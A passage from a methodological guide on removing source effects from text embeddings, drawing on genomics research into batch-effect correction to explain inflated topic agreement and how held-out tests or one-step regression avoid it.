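If labeling isn't feasible, the researcher can avoid the offset by searching or clustering each source separately, and can then match the clusters by reading them. The researcher can also run the analysis with and without erasure and rely only on findings that appear in both.

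### Exaggerated agreement with the labels

If a researcher uses topic labels to fit an eraser and then measures how well the erased embeddings agree with the same labels, the agreement may look stronger than it is.

Genomics researchers have studied this problem in detail. They measure gene activity in batches, which differ for technical reasons, and then compare groups such as treated and untreated cells. Batches correspond to sources and groups to topics. *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* (Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig, 2015) examines the two usual corrections. One of them, subtracting each batch's mean, shrinks real differences between groups if the groups are unevenly spread over the batches, and can create false differences between other groups. Mean subtraction has the same two effects on document topics.

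The alternative is to estimate batch and group effects together and subtract only the batch effects. For documents, this would mean estimating how tweets differ from bills on the same topic, then subtracting that difference from every tweet. The resulting group differences are correct on average. But the estimated batch effect contains some error, so subtracting it shifts every measurement in the batch by that same error. If a batch consists mostly of one group, the error looks like a difference between groups. Later analyses that treat the corrected data as free of batch effects do not account for this error.

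Nygaard and colleagues demonstrated this by feeding random numbers into ComBat, a popular correction program, and telling it which groups to preserve. Tests on the output showed far too many significant differences between groups that did not differ. Using the same procedure on real data comparing a multiple sclerosis drug with its generic version, they found 2,011 genes with different activity. When they included the batch in the statistical model instead of correcting the data beforehand, only 11 remained. The groups in that experiment were spread very unevenly across batches, and some batches contained only one of the two drugs. In an experiment with a more even spread, the counts were 1,003 and 377.

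Their formulas imply that, with two equally common topics and two equally large sources, n corrected documents contain only as much information about the difference between topics as (1 − ρ²)n documents in a balanced design. At ρ = 0.8, 1,000 corrected documents are equivalent to 360 balanced ones. If the embeddings contained no topic information, the squared distance between the two topic means would still be, on average, 2.8 times as large as chance would produce in 1,000 independent documents.

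A larger collection does not correct this ratio. Nygaard and colleagues found the same inflation with 12, 120 and 1,200 samples. But the false difference shrinks as the collection grows, so with many thousands of documents it will be negligible next to the difference between immigration and health. It matters more for significance tests, closely related topics and small collections. *Reassessment of Reliability and Reproducibility for Triple-Negative Breast Cancer Subtyping* (2022) shows a risk for clustering. Without correction, patient data from different studies formed separate clusters, but removing batch effects across measurement platforms made the clusters less stable.

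The first safeguard is to measure agreement on documents that were not used to fit the eraser, so that chance patterns in the labelled sample don't count twice. The error in the estimated source difference still affects the new documents, so the fitting sample should be large compared with the test sample, or the test sample should be balanced. Comparing topics only within each source also works, because the error is then the same for every document in the comparison.

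A researcher can also leave the embeddings unchanged and account for the source in the analysis. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction* (2021) calls this a one-step method, as opposed to correcting the data before analysing them. Nygaard and colleagues recommend the one-step method when a balanced design is impossible. For document similarity, one could regress the dot product of each pair of raw embeddings on two indicators, one for a shared topic and one for a shared source. In the two-number example, this recovers the topic term exactly at any ρ below 1. The regression can measure how strongly the embeddings reflect topic, but it cannot replace an eraser for clustering or search because it does not produce embeddings.
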